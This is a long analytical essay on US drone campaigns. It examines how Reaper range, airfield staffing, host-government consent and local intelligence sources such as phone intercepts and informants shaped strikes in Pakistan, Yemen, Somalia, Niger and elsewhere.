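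The sceptics were closer to the truth about the drawbacks of distance. The Pentagon's policy office told the Inspector General that the flight to Afghanistan and the fuel reserved for the return left the drones only a limited time over the country, and that it wanted an aircraft able to stay longer. Kurilla acknowledged in 2022 that the distance and the constant demand for surveillance had strained the Reapers, according to Aviation Week's *CENTCOM Pick Outlines Pace Of Afghanistan Over-The-Horizon Ops*.

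Much of the remaining disagreement was about the purpose of the flights. Pettyjohn wanted to keep terrorist groups under pressure, and thought this could be done partly by making them aware that armed drones were probably overhead. A few hours of surveillance a day may be enough for this. Venable was asking whether the United States could find a target and hit it before it moved. If no drone is already overhead, a Reaper arriving from Qatar five hours later is much less useful for that.

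### What a drone airfield contains

The standard set of equipment for one orbit is four aircraft, a ground control station and a satellite link. The Reaper version cost $56.5 million in 2011 prices. It needs 59 people at the forward base and 49 at the distant control centre, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 paper partly funded by General Atomics and published by CSIS, another Washington think tank. More than half of these people are mechanics, most of them at the forward base.

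The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) similarly counts 212 people: 63 at the airfield (55 mechanics, four pilots and four camera operators), 54 in mission control, and 95 who process the video and other intelligence. Only the airfield staff have to be near the war. The Air Force's own figure for the total, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, was about 170.

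Mission control needs 10 pilots and 10 camera operators for each orbit to cover shifts, leave and training. GAO's *Air Force*, a review by Congress's auditors, records that the service made this ratio its minimum in November 2015. Under the older method of landing by hand, another pilot and camera operator had to stand by at the airfield for the whole mission in case the drone came back early.

The Air Force developed these staffing levels for wars in which the airfield was fairly close. An orbit over Kabul flown from Qatar would need more people. In the worked example for 2,400 kilometres, five drones are in the air on average, four of them travelling, so the standard set of four aircraft is too small. At 10 crews per aircraft, controlling all five would take 50 crews. Mechanics would also have more servicing to do, because the drones fly a combined 120 hours a day to provide 24 hours of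 coverage, compared with about 25 hours at 150 kilometres.

Some of this work does not need military pilots. In *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon, Norton (2016) proposed that civilian government employees fly the drones to and from the target area. He estimated that using civilians for this and similar work in the United States would save the Air Force $68.3 million over its multi-year budget plan. Contractors already did much of the maintenance at forward bases.

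An airfield can also run out of room. During the period the leaked study covered, the number of Predators in Djibouti doubled, and they shared Camp Lemonnier, the main American base, with other military aircraft. Frequent U-28 flights made the work of Djibouti's air traffic controllers even harder. In 2013, after a series of crashes, the military moved its drones to another airstrip in the country.

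Setting up a new base also takes time. Airmen normally remove a Reaper's wings, pack it in a box, fly it on a large transport plane, then reassemble and test it. When crews in the Middle East flew Reapers directly to a new base, the move took less than a tenth of the time, a general told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*In CENTCOM First, MQ-9 Reapers Fly to New Assignment*). Landing by satellite link makes such moves even easier.

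### Longer flights, ships and refuelling stops

The most direct way to offset distance is to carry more fuel. An extended-range Reaper carries 6,000 pounds instead of 4,000, which raises its maximum endurance from 27 hours to 34. The journey takes no longer, so all seven extra hours can be spent watching the target. That increases time on station by 27 per cent at a distance of 150 kilometres, and by 62 per cent over Kabul, from 11.3 hours to 18.3 at 300 km/h. These are best cases, and Kurilla's figures suggest that real flights fell well short of them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-Range Reaper Goes to War*, the extended-range model first flew in combat from Kandahar in Afghanistan, so its longer reach was not yet making up for the loss of a nearby base.

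Kurilla told the Senate in 2023 that his command was investing in high-altitude surveillance systems able to fly for days or weeks. Flights that long make even a slow aircraft practical. One that travels at only 100 km/h but stays up for 10 days would spend about a fifth of its flight getting to Kabul and back.

Such a system would still have to match what the Reaper can do on arrival. Major General Alexus Grynkewich, then the command's director of operations, said in December 2021 that nothing else had the Reaper's combination of sensors, which includes live video and signals interception. A surveillance system without missiles would also need another aircraft to fly the same distance to carry out the strike.

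Launching drones from ships can shorten the flight to their target area. The leaked study recommended basing more drones at sea to supplement those on land, partly because political obstacles made new bases hard to build. The special operations command already flew two types of drone from ships off Somalia, the Fire Scout helicopter and the small Scan Eagle, both much smaller than a Reaper. In summer 2012, the Fire Scouts and contractor-operated drones in Ethiopia finally gave commanders the minimum number of drones they wanted for Somalia.

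Afghanistan has no coast, so the obvious ships to use were aircraft carriers in the Arabian Sea. Pettyjohn calculated that the Navy would have to commit at least three of its 11 carriers to keep one there. The carriers' short-range fighters would need Air Force tankers to refuel them in the air and would still have to cross Pakistan.

Refuelling on the ground comes closest to replacing a base. A Reaper that can land for fuel and missiles 500 kilometres from its target can fly repeated missions from there, making the long flight to the Gulf only for major repairs. In the worked example, this raises its time on station from 4 hours to 16.7. The Reaper flown from Florida in December 2022 made such a stop. For Afghanistan, the stop would have to be in Pakistan or Central Asia, where American officials were still negotiating for a base in February 2022.

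## Permission from host governments

Every part of the system that stands on foreign soil or crosses foreign airspace, including a refuelling stop near the target, needs the consent of that country's government. Host-nation consent covers four separate permissions, which different governments may control.

| Permission | What it allows | Governments that could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Basing | Keeping drones, fuel and mechanics at an airfield | Pakistan, Niger, Djibouti, Qatar |
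| Overflight | Crossing a country on the way to the target | Pakistan, for flights from Qatar to Afghanistan; Spain, in the 2026 war with Iran |
| Relay | Passing control signals through a ground station | Germany |
| Strike | Firing at people on the country's territory | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia |

A host government can grant some permissions and withhold others. Niger allowed American drones to fly from its capital starting in 2013 but did not agree to let them carry missiles until late 2017.

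If Iran let American drones fly straight from Qatar to Kabul, a Reaper in the earlier worked example would have 6.7 hours over the city instead of 4.3, and an orbit would take 3.6 launches a day instead of 5.5. Iran's refusal therefore adds about two launches a day for every orbit and makes Pakistan's permission indispensable.

### Pakistan's bargain

On 17 June 2004, in the first known fatal American drone strike in Pakistan, the CIA killed Nek Mohammad, a Taliban commander whom Pakistan wanted dead. The strike also killed two children. In exchange for Mohammad's killing, Pakistan opened airspace that the agency had long sought, which allowed later strikes. Airwars' *The Bush Years* reproduces the terms as The New York Times later reported them. Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, would approve each strike. Drones could fly only in narrow parts of the tribal areas, which kept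 them away from Pakistan's nuclear facilities and from camps where militants trained for attacks in India. The United States would never acknowledge the strikes, and Pakistan would either claim them or keep quiet. Pervez Musharraf, the president at the time, told the journalist Steve Coll that he also received helicopters with precision weapons and equipment for night flying.

The ISI approved each of the first four strikes in advance, between June 2004 and December 2005, and the CIA showed ISI officers video from the drones. Keeping the strikes secret was harder. After the fourth, a local photographer took pictures of the remains of an American missile. In January 2006 a strike aimed at Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, killed up to 18 civilians, and Pakistan summoned the American ambassador to protest. When an attack on a religious school killed more than 80 people that October,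 the Pakistani army at first said it had carried out the attack. An aide to Musharraf explained that this had seemed less damaging than blaming the Americans.

By most accounts, President Bush decided in mid-2008 that the CIA no longer needed Pakistan's permission for each strike. *Inside the CIA's "Kill List"* (Priest, 2011) lists 35 strikes in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 117 in 2010. Pakistan's government usually condemned the strikes publicly, and the CIA sometimes paused them until the anger subsided, but privately Pakistan was still helping. Pakistanis worked beside American and British intelligence officers at a coordination centre near Peshawar, and Pakistan let American eavesdropping aircraft into the country.

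The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2012 that the CIA sent Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, a fax about once a month naming the areas where its drones would fly. The ISI had stopped replying after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. American officials took the silence as consent, partly because the Pakistani military still kept other aircraft out of the drones' way.

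### The eviction from Shamsi

The CIA had also been flying drones from Shamsi, a desert airstrip in south-western Pakistan that the government had leased to the United Arab Emirates in the 1990s. Pakistan's defence minister announced in June 2011 that he had told the Americans to leave, but they stayed. On 26 November American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts. Pakistan then gave the United States 15 days to leave Shamsi, and the Americans left on 11 December.

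After losing Shamsi, the CIA still had drones at Jalalabad in eastern Afghanistan, which was closer to many of its targets. Jalalabad is about 160 kilometres from Miranshah, the main town of North Waziristan, where many of the strikes fell. Shamsi is about 740 kilometres from Miranshah. On the same assumptions as before, a Reaper from Jalalabad can spend almost 19 hours over the town, compared with 15 from Shamsi. The CIA had stopped launching armed flights from Shamsi before it lost the base. The Washington Post reported in July 2011 that these flights had ended three months earlier. After the border attack, the strikes stopped for almost two months before resuming. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted about 50 strikes in 2012.

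Pakistan's other reprisal, closing the roads that carried NATO supplies into Afghanistan, was far more costly. US defence secretary Leon Panetta told the Senate that using other routes cost about $100 million a month. The roads reopened in July 2012, after seven months, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said she was sorry for the soldiers' deaths. Pakistan's parliament had voted in April for an end to drone strikes, but the CIA carried out another before the month was over.

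The strikes that the United States carried out after Pakistan withdrew permission for the base are poor evidence that it could have kept striking after a firm refusal. Pakistan had let its permission for the strikes themselves become ambiguous. Its government condemned them but kept the airspace clear for them, and it never ordered its fighter aircraft to shoot down the slow, propeller-driven drones, though they could have.

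### The unanimity rule in Yemen and Somalia

On paper, the host government had a veto in the military's campaigns in Yemen and Somalia. A chart in The Intercept's copy of the leaked Pentagon study of May 2013 shows how a strike was approved. Once the president approved a named target, the task force had 60 days to act. The task force, the regional command and the host government then had to agree to the strike itself ("all must concur or no strike occurs"). The American ambassador and the CIA's station chief in the country also had to approve.

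In practice, host governments had less say. Somalia's minister of national security told The Intercept that the Americans informed his president and foreign minister "sometimes ahead of time, sometimes during the operation". Notice during an operation left the government little chance to veto it. The minister knew of no case where Somali officials had objected, and assumed that the United States would respect an objection.

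In Yemen, President Ali Abdullah Saleh gave the CIA and the special operations command general permission to operate, and Priest reports that commanders in the region then decided on strikes. In June 2011, after a bomb had injured Saleh and he had left the country, President Obama secretly ordered many more strikes without asking anyone in Yemen. A former senior Yemeni official told The Intercept that the Americans had almost never coordinated strikes with Saleh. Under his successor, Abdu Rabbu Mansour Hadi, who openly supported the drone campaign, the official said there was "a big chance we'd be in the loop". By 2015 the Houthi movement held the capital, and the official thought the Americans no longer told anybody because nobody was in charge.

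The rule therefore described the relationship with Hadi fairly well, and he did not want to refuse. Yemen's parliament voted against drone strikes in December 2013, after one hit a wedding convoy, but the vote was not binding and the strikes continued.

Approval problems sometimes hindered strikes. The leaked study traces the hunt in Somalia for a man code-named Peckham. A strike on 23 June 2011 failed, and the study lists "problems with approval authorities" among the reasons, along with a naval command problem and an aircraft fault. It is unclear whose approval was at issue. The military killed Peckham seven months later.

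For the Yemen campaign, the US military flew drones from Djibouti, and from mid-2011 the CIA flew its own from a base in Saudi Arabia. Eviction from Djibouti would therefore not have ended the strikes, but the military would have lost its closest runway to much of Yemen and a good deal of its reach into Somalia.

### Niger closes the Agadez base

The United States had no comparable backup for its drone operations in Niger. It spent about $110 million building a base outside Agadez, in the Saharan centre of the country, and began flying from it in November 2019. Its Reaper drones mostly watched armed groups across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

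On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard overthrew Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum. The new military government closed the airspace, and the drones stopped flying for several weeks until American officials negotiated their return. The base stayed open, but it was useless without overflight permission. In March 2024, after a tense visit by an American delegation that raised Niger's dealings with Russia and Iran, the government cancelled the military agreement. American forces handed over the Agadez base on 5 August, after less than five years of service, and had left the country by mid-September.

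Its location made it hard to replace. The table below uses the same assumptions as before and straight-line distances to Gao, a town in eastern Mali in the middle of the region's insurgency.

| Airfield | Distance to Gao | Time on station | Launches a day for one orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agadez, Niger | 860 km | 14.3 hours | 1.7 |
| Accra, Ghana | 1,190 km | 12.1 hours | 2.0 |
| Sigonella, Sicily | 2,770 km | 1.5 hours | about 16 |
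| Djibouti | about 4,650 km | out of range | impossible |

A base in a coastal West African state would have been a good substitute for Agadez, though it would have required one more launch every three days. The United States had trouble finding a government that would accept the drones. American officials talked to several coastal governments before and after the eviction but did not quickly find a replacement. Mali and Burkina Faso are closer, but their military governments had expelled French troops and turned to Russia. Continuous coverage from existing American bases in Sicily and Djibouti was impractical or impossible.

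General Michael Langley, then head of the US military command for Africa, said in May 2025 that the withdrawal from Niger had left the United States unable to monitor the Sahel's armed groups closely. The distances support his claim, though he had a reason to stress the value of a base his command had lost. Some surveillance did resume. In December 2025, more than a year after the last Americans had left Niger, Reuters reported that a contractor's plane was flying from Ghana over Nigeria, but a single crewed plane cannot provide the continuous coverage of a drone orbit.

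### Germany and the relay station

Germany could have refused to let the control signals pass through Ramstein but never did. The US Air Force told the German defence ministry in April 2010 and November 2011 that it was setting up a satellite relay station at the base, partly to steer armed drones abroad. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) recounts that the German side replied that it had no objection to the building.

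In August 2012 an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber. The German government would not stop the United States from using Ramstein for drone strikes in Yemen, so their relatives sued Germany in 2014 to force it to. An administrative court in Cologne dismissed the case in 2015.

The appeal court in Münster partly agreed with the family in March 2019. According to Talmon, it found signs that past strikes involving Ramstein had broken international law and that more such strikes were likely. It also had considerable doubts about whether American practice in Yemen respected the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell fighters from civilians. The court ordered Germany to take suitable measures to ensure that drone operations using Ramstein complied with international law, but did not order it to close the relay. The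 Federal Administrative Court overturned this order in November 2020 because it considered the government's diplomatic efforts sufficient, according to *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), a statement by ECCHR, the human rights organisation that supported the family.

Two of the relatives took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025. The court held that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even abroad. An individual cannot sue on the basis of that mandate. It becomes a duty that a court can enforce only under two conditions, which Völkerrechtsblog's *The Illusion of Compliance* summarises:

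1. There is a sufficient connection to German state authority.
2. There is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the applicable international law.

The victims do not have to be German or live in Germany. Frau and Brunner understand the court to have found a connection to Germany, because the relay station was central to the drone operations and had been built there for that purpose. But osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court left Germany's responsibility open. The outcome did not depend on this question, because the claim failed on the risk of systematic violations.

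To prove that risk, a claimant needs weighty evidence, which may come from international courts or human rights organisations. Isolated violations are not enough, and past violations are only an indication of future ones. German judges must also give great weight to their own government's reading of international law, as long as that reading is defensible. The disputed questions were whom the United States may treat as a target and how many civilian deaths it may accept. The court found the American positions on both defensible and saw no systematic departure from them.

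A government that wants to keep an ally happy thus has a large say in whether the ally's conduct counts as a risk. Nils Schmid, a state secretary at the defence ministry, welcomed "the necessary leeway" that the judgment gave German security policy, according to DW's *US drone war* (2025). The family's lawyer, Andreas Schüller, pointed out that German courts can now hear such cases. The next complaint to rely on the judgment, about German arms exports to Israel, also failed when the court declined to hear it in February 2026.

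The signals continued throughout the family's eleven-year lawsuit. If Germany had withdrawn its permission, the United States would have needed another ground station with a view of the right satellites. Moving would have cost money and perhaps caused some months of disruption, but many more countries could have hosted a relay than an airfield, because a relay can be much farther from the target.

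### Spain and Britain in the 2026 war with Iran

Spain and Britain refused the use of their bases when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. These refusals mostly concerned crewed bombers and tankers, so they are evidence about access to foreign bases and airspace in general, and only indirectly about drones.

Spain continued to refuse. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that the United States could not use the bases at Rota and Morón for the war, and that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with it, including those of refuelling aircraft. The Aviationist (2026) reported that many American tankers had already left the Spanish bases in early March. The United States had reportedly also considered using Morón for its bombers.

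Britain reversed its decision on American use of its bases almost at once, after Iran struck a British air base in Cyprus, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the US military presence in Europe*, an analysis from the Warsaw research centre OSW. On 1 March Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that American forces could use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", to destroy Iranian missiles at source. On 20 March the government extended the permission to cover strikes on the missile sites Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The bases were Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean and Fairford in western England. B-1 bombers were at Fairford from 6 March, and B-52s joined them three days later.

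How far the bombers had to fly to reach Iran depended on which governments let them through their airspace. The Aviationist estimates that flying from Fairford instead of Morón added many hours to each flight. This is plausible for bombers that flew out over the Atlantic and around Portugal. By a rough measurement, that detour adds 2,000 kilometres each way, or about five hours to a return flight at 800 km/h. Other bombers crossed France, which adds much less. In a straight line, Fairford is about 500 kilometres closer to Tehran than Morón is, but that line crosses much of Europe.

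Spain could not close every route, because the law of the sea guarantees ships and aircraft passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. B-2 bombers flying from Missouri to Iran took this route while talking to Spanish air traffic controllers.

The United States could still refuel its aircraft along the way without Spain because it had many other places to base its tankers. OSW counts about 50 tankers in the Azores, Britain and Germany, about 35 around the Mediterranean and in Bulgaria, and about 65 in the Middle East. Portugal also kept its airfield in the Azores open to American aircraft in transit. Refueling would have been harder if Britain, Portugal and Germany had all refused as well.

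### Reapers for Colombia and Ecuador

In autumn 2026 the United States moved Reapers to Ecuador and Colombia, whose governments wanted them. American officials told The New York Times that a small number had gone there from Africa for use against drug traffickers, according to Teleamazonas' *EE.UU. traslada drones MQ-9 Reaper a Ecuador y Colombia* (2026). Colombia was to receive three on loan and arrange to acquire a fourth. Ecuador's defence minister, Gian Carlo Loffredo, confirmed that his country had two already operating, according to Radio Santa Fe's *EE.UU envía a Colombia y Ecuador poderosos drones de ataque* (2026). *What Will Growing MQ-9 Presence Mean for SOUTHCOM?* (South, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also transferred an undisclosed number from its command for Africa to its command for Latin America.

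Both governments had their own reasons for agreeing. *Con tres poderosos drones de combate Trump le da un espaldarazo* (García, 2026) connects the Colombian loan with the war plans of the new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, and his generals. In Ecuador, voters had refused in November 2025 to lift a constitutional ban on foreign military bases. Lending drones to the host government avoids the question of foreign bases, at least formally.

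Deploying drones takes time even when the host government is willing. By 20 August, the Colombian press was describing the loan of US Reaper drones. On 1 October the government was still checking whether the drones' arrival had to go before Congress, according to Semana's *Gobierno revisa si la llegada de modernos drones de EE. UU* (2026). Minuto30's *Reportan llegada de drones Reaper a Colombia* (2026) carried reports of their arrival on 30 October, and in November Pulzo's *Drones contra aviones* (2026) was still calling for them to take off at once.

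The loans also let host governments decide where the aircraft fly, because they hold the aircraft themselves. Pakistan could do this only through an agreement that the CIA gradually stopped observing. How much control Colombia and Ecuador have in practice depends on who supplies the satellite link, the spare parts and the missiles, and for a Reaper the obvious supplier is the United States.

### Whether a refusal can stop the strikes

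In Niger, one government's decision ended most of the surveillance, which supports the view that host consent restrains drone warfare. After being refused at Shamsi and Morón, however, the United States found other hosts. The outcomes differed mainly because of the neighbouring countries. A Reaper with 20 hours of endurance spends half of it flying to and from a target 1,500 kilometres away, so a substitute airfield has to be roughly within that distance and belong to a willing government. Waziristan bordered Afghanistan, where many American troops were based, but Niger had no comparable neighbour.

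That also makes the Pakistani case weaker evidence for the reply than it looks. The CIA could manage without Shamsi because the United States had runways in neighboring Afghanistan, where it was fighting a ground war that cost far more than any drone base. It lost those runways when the war ended in 2021.

Permission to strike has been the easiest of the four permissions to ignore. A government can close a base by surrounding it or cutting off its fuel, but to stop a drone that arrives from elsewhere, it has to shoot the aircraft down or threaten something else the attacker values. Pakistan closed the supply roads and obtained an apology for its dead soldiers, but it then reopened the roads while the strikes continued. Hosts can also withhold the intelligence they supply, which may hurt the attacker more than a protest would.

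Officials sometimes plan around a possible refusal, so it never appears in the record. The CIA put its pilots in Virginia to avoid asking Germany for permission to fire from German soil. The prospect of a refusal changed the design of the whole system, but no one has identified a strike that it prevented.

Host governments that are hard to replace often take more money instead of refusing access. In February 2009, Kyrgyzstan ordered American forces out of Manas air base, a hub for tankers and for troops on their way to Afghanistan. That summer it agreed to let them stay after the annual rent rose from about $17 million to $60 million. Djibouti lies between Yemen and Somalia, a position few countries can match. In 2014 it renewed the lease on Camp Lemonnier and raised the annual rent from $38 million to $63 million.

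## Finding the target: informants, intercepted phones and local partners

Host governments also hold much of the information about whom to strike. A Reaper's camera can follow a man for hours, but the crew first has to know which man to follow and where to start looking. In the American campaigns, this information came from prisoners, informants, intercepted phones and other governments' intelligence services, much of it from close to the target.

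### The targeting cycle

American special operations forces divide a manhunt into five steps: find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. The cycle became doctrine in Iraq and Afghanistan in the mid-2000s, when General Stanley McChrystal led the Joint Special Operations Command.

| Step | What happens | What it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts identify a person as a target and learn roughly where he lives and whom he meets | Informants' reports, intercepted calls, statements by earlier prisoners |
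| Fix | They establish exactly where he is at a given moment | A phone signal, live video, a watcher nearby |
| Finish | Forces kill or capture him | An armed drone or a raiding party |
| Exploit | People on the spot collect papers, phones and computers, and question prisoners | Physical access to the place and the people |
| Analyse | Analysts turn this material into new names and addresses | The captured material; the analysts can be anywhere |

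Intelligence gathered in one raid helps find targets for the next. A captured phone holds a list of contacts, and a prisoner may know where they sleep. McChrystal has said that his force in Iraq went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, largely because each raid produced leads for others.

A missile strike ends the targeting cycle of find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse at the third step. The Intercept reported that strikes made up 75 per cent of operations in a leaked Pentagon study of Yemen and Somalia, and that there was typically nobody on the ground afterwards to search the house or question survivors. Acting against a target there took months to years, compared with days to weeks in Iraq and Afghanistan.

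The cycle behaves like a chain reaction. If a share q of operations end in a killing, a capture yields c usable leads on average and a killing yields k, then the average number of leads from each operation is

L = (1 − q)·c + q·k

A campaign generates its own targets when L, the average number of leads each operation produces, is above 1. In a hypothetical campaign, each capture yields 1.5 leads, each killing yields 0.1, and each lead allows one operation. If a quarter of operations end in a killing and the rest in a capture, L is 1.15 and the campaign grows. If three-quarters end in a killing, L is 0.45, and one lead from outside produces only 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, operations before the leads run out. A force that mostly kills its targets therefore needs a constant supply of leads from other sources.

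A killing can produce leads, because survivors telephone one another and gather to bury the dead. On 23 June 2009 the CIA killed a Taliban commander in South Waziristan and fired missiles at his funeral later that day, reportedly in the hope that Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, would attend. The missiles killed dozens of people but not Mehsud, whom the CIA killed in another strike that August.

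The Pentagon study recommended more captures by host countries' forces, with small teams of American advisers to help question prisoners and collect documents. General Joseph Votel, then head of US special operations, said in July 2015 that his troops learned far more from capturing someone than from killing him. But Mother Jones (2015) quotes the journalist Jeremy Scahill's finding that handing such operations to local forces under President Bush regularly led to torture and extrajudicial killings. The proposal would also have required Americans on the ground, which a remote campaign is meant to make unnecessary.

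### Intercepted phones in Yemen and Somalia

Without prisoners or captured papers, the task force in Yemen and Somalia had to rely on signals intelligence for more than half of what it knew about its targets. Foreign partners supplied much of that signals intelligence. The rest of what the task force knew came from human intelligence, mostly from the CIA. The study rated both types of intelligence as slower and less focused than material from interrogations and searches.

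Phone intelligence was also scarce in Yemen and Somalia. Analysts received 8,900 reports a month from mobile phone data in Afghanistan, 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. The gap owes more to the presence of American troops in Afghanistan than to population, which was about 30 million there and perhaps 25 million in Yemen. The United States had tens of thousands of troops in Afghanistan, where it could put listening equipment on the ground, and it was hunting many more people. The weaknesses listed for Yemen and Somalia in slides reproduced by The Intercept are a lack of "core" access to signals (presumably access inside the phone networks), little collection on the ground, and poor equipment in the air.

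*Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12 billion calls and texts from about six million customers of one Yemeni phone company. The records run from January 2010 to October 2012, which includes the whole period of the Pentagon study, and average about 350 million a month. They are raw data, so their number is not directly comparable with a count of finished intelligence reports. A local partner still matters because the phone company held a record of who had called whom across half the country's adult population, while an aircraft could pick up only the phones within range of its antenna.

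Phone company records locate a phone only by the tower that handled the call, so they would not have been enough to aim a missile. An aircraft still had to fly over and measure the phone's position.

### The phone and the person holding it

Mobile networks identify SIM cards and handsets by their numbers. Equipment on a drone can use those numbers to locate a phone, but it cannot identify who is carrying it. The owner may have lent it, sold it or left it at home. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones", a former drone operator told The Intercept (2014). He said that the people killed might have been terrorists, or relatives with no part in the target's activities. He also said that some Taliban leaders knew about the tracking and mixed up their SIM cards at meetings so that everyone left with a different one.

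A caller can also deceive the people listening. Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, gave the example of a known militant in Somalia who says on the phone that "the wedding" is about to happen. The call might put Europe and the United States on alert even if it meant nothing. Flynn wanted a human source to confirm that the man was really there, because the listeners had intercepted only the phone.

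The rules in Yemen and Somalia were meant to prevent such mistakes. A strike required "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence, with no intelligence to the contrary. In practice, these were usually a phone signal and video. A British intelligence document on Afghanistan describes one way to combine them, by watching a building, following each person who leaves, and checking whether the phone moves with them. Clothing and gait could further confirm the match.

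How much the video adds depends on what the crew knows to look for. Let p be the probability, from the phone alone, that the man on the screen is the target. Let s be the chance that the target would show some visible feature, and f the chance that another man would. If the crew sees the feature, the probability becomes

P = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

If p is 0.7, again an invented figure, and the feature is a limp that the target shows 90 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of other men share, P rises to about 98 per cent. If the feature is a beard that the target shows 95 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of other men share, P is only about 73 per cent. The beard adds almost nothing, although the crew can say that two kinds of intelligence agree.

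The file on Peckham, whom the task force hunted in Somalia, shows a crew checking a target's identity by sight and by signals intelligence. On 12 January 2012 a white SUV arrived at a place under surveillance. About an hour later the crew noted an adult with heavy strides and a slight limp, whom they took to be Peckham. They followed a vehicle that morning and obtained a match from signals intelligence, but did not fire. A crew can use a limp to identify a man only if someone who knows him has described it or has identified him in earlier footage.

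Limited equipment made the task harder. Only some of the Reapers had high-definition video at the time, and most aircraft in the region could not collect data on the numbers that phones dialled. The study treated these gaps mainly as a cause of missed opportunities and barely discussed the chance of killing the wrong person.

### Informants in Pakistan's tribal areas

The CIA had much better human sources in Pakistan than the military had in Yemen or Somalia. Strikes against named people in Pakistan reportedly depended on large networks of informants, according to Johnston and Sarbahi's *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016). Some informants worked for Pakistani intelligence, and others for the CIA's own Afghan and Pakistani agents.

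Informants usually worked for money. In a video from April 2009, a 19-year-old named Habib ur Rehman said he had received $122 to drop small electronic chips, wrapped in cigarette paper, at houses used by al-Qaeda and the Taliban. He expected thousands more if a strike succeeded, and said he had begun throwing the chips all over the place. Residents of Waziristan often told reporters about such chips, which were supposed to guide the missiles. Because the Taliban filmed this confession and then shot him, it is poor evidence that the chips existed, but much better evidence that militants believed in them and killed people because of that belief.

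In North Waziristan, a group calling itself the Khorasan Mujahideen specialised in hunting spies. Its members seized suspects, recorded confessions and left bodies by the road as a warning. Residents said that many of the dead had not spied for anyone. Militants also suspected tribal elders, who dealt with the government on their communities' behalf. The data used by Johnston and Sarbahi imply about 22 attacks on elders in the tribal areas between January 2007 and September 2011.

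Reprisals on this scale could have cut off the supply of informants. Johnston and Sarbahi think they did not, because the CIA still carried out about 400 strikes. But they also say that phone tracking had reduced the need for human sources, so the strikes could have continued because phone interception, or Pakistan's own agencies, made up for lost informants.

Fear of informants also damaged the armed groups. Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* draws on interviews with surviving mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Leaders and fighters suspected each other of spying for the drone program, and this suspicion made it hard for the groups to absorb new recruits. An informant could therefore harm a group without reporting anything useful, as long as its members knew that some informants existed.

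### The bombing at Khost

An informant can also work for the other side. In January 2009, Jordan's intelligence service arrested Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor who wrote for jihadist websites. Believing it had recruited him, the service sent him to Pakistan's tribal areas. He sent back convincing material, including video of himself with a senior al-Qaeda figure. Then he reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader.

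Humam al-Balawi was an informant run by Jordanian intelligence, and no CIA officer had met him. To question him in person, the agency arranged a meeting on 30 December 2009 at its base near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, where officers helped choose drone targets across the border in Pakistan. Balawi was driven through the gates without being searched, and more than a dozen people were waiting for him. He blew himself up, killing seven CIA officers and contractors, his Jordanian handler and the Afghan driver. An internal CIA review later found that a Jordanian officer had warned CIA staff in Amman weeks earlier that Balawi might be setting a trap, but the staff had not passed the warning on.

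The people killed in the bombing had faced the dangers that remote control removed for the pilots. Their work required them to be near the border and to meet a stranger whom another government had vouched for, because nobody else had offered a way to reach Zawahiri. The CIA carried out about 11 drone strikes in the three weeks after the bombing, so it still had other sources or existing targets to work from. But it had lost several of the people who knew most about al-Qaeda in the tribal areas.

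### A partner's silence and a hidden cellar

A local partner can mislead an ally by withholding information. In May 2010 an American strike in Marib province, Yemen, killed the deputy governor, Jabir al-Shabwani, who was apparently meeting al-Qaeda members to persuade them to surrender. His tribe attacked an oil pipeline in revenge. US officials later told The Wall Street Journal that the Yemenis had not told them he would be there. "We think we got played", one said. Yemen's government disputed their account.

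The Americans could not easily have checked who was at the gathering. They knew of it partly through the Yemeni government, and an overhead camera would have shown a group of men but not that one of them was a government mediator. John Abizaid, a retired general, and Rosa Brooks, a former Pentagon official, later warned in a report on drones that host governments may use the United States to remove their political enemies.

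More surveillance does not always reveal who is in a building. In January 2015 a CIA drone struck a compound near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan and killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American aid contractor Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. In April President Obama said the United States had relied on hundreds of hours of surveillance, nearly continuous in the last days before the strike. The CIA had reportedly counted four people in the compound, all presumed militants, but then watched survivors remove six bodies.

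Drone video cannot show a hostage whose captors never let him outside, and he carries no phone to intercept. A guard, cook or neighbour might have known he was there, but the CIA either had no such source or had none who told it. Closer airfields would have let drones stay overhead longer, but that would have done little to prevent this error.

### Signature strikes

The CIA did not know the names of the people it was targeting in that compound, but had concluded from what it saw that they belonged to al-Qaeda. This was a signature strike, which targets people whose behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants, such as training with weapons at a camp or driving in a convoy towards the Afghan border. A personality strike, by contrast, targets a specific person the attacker has identified.

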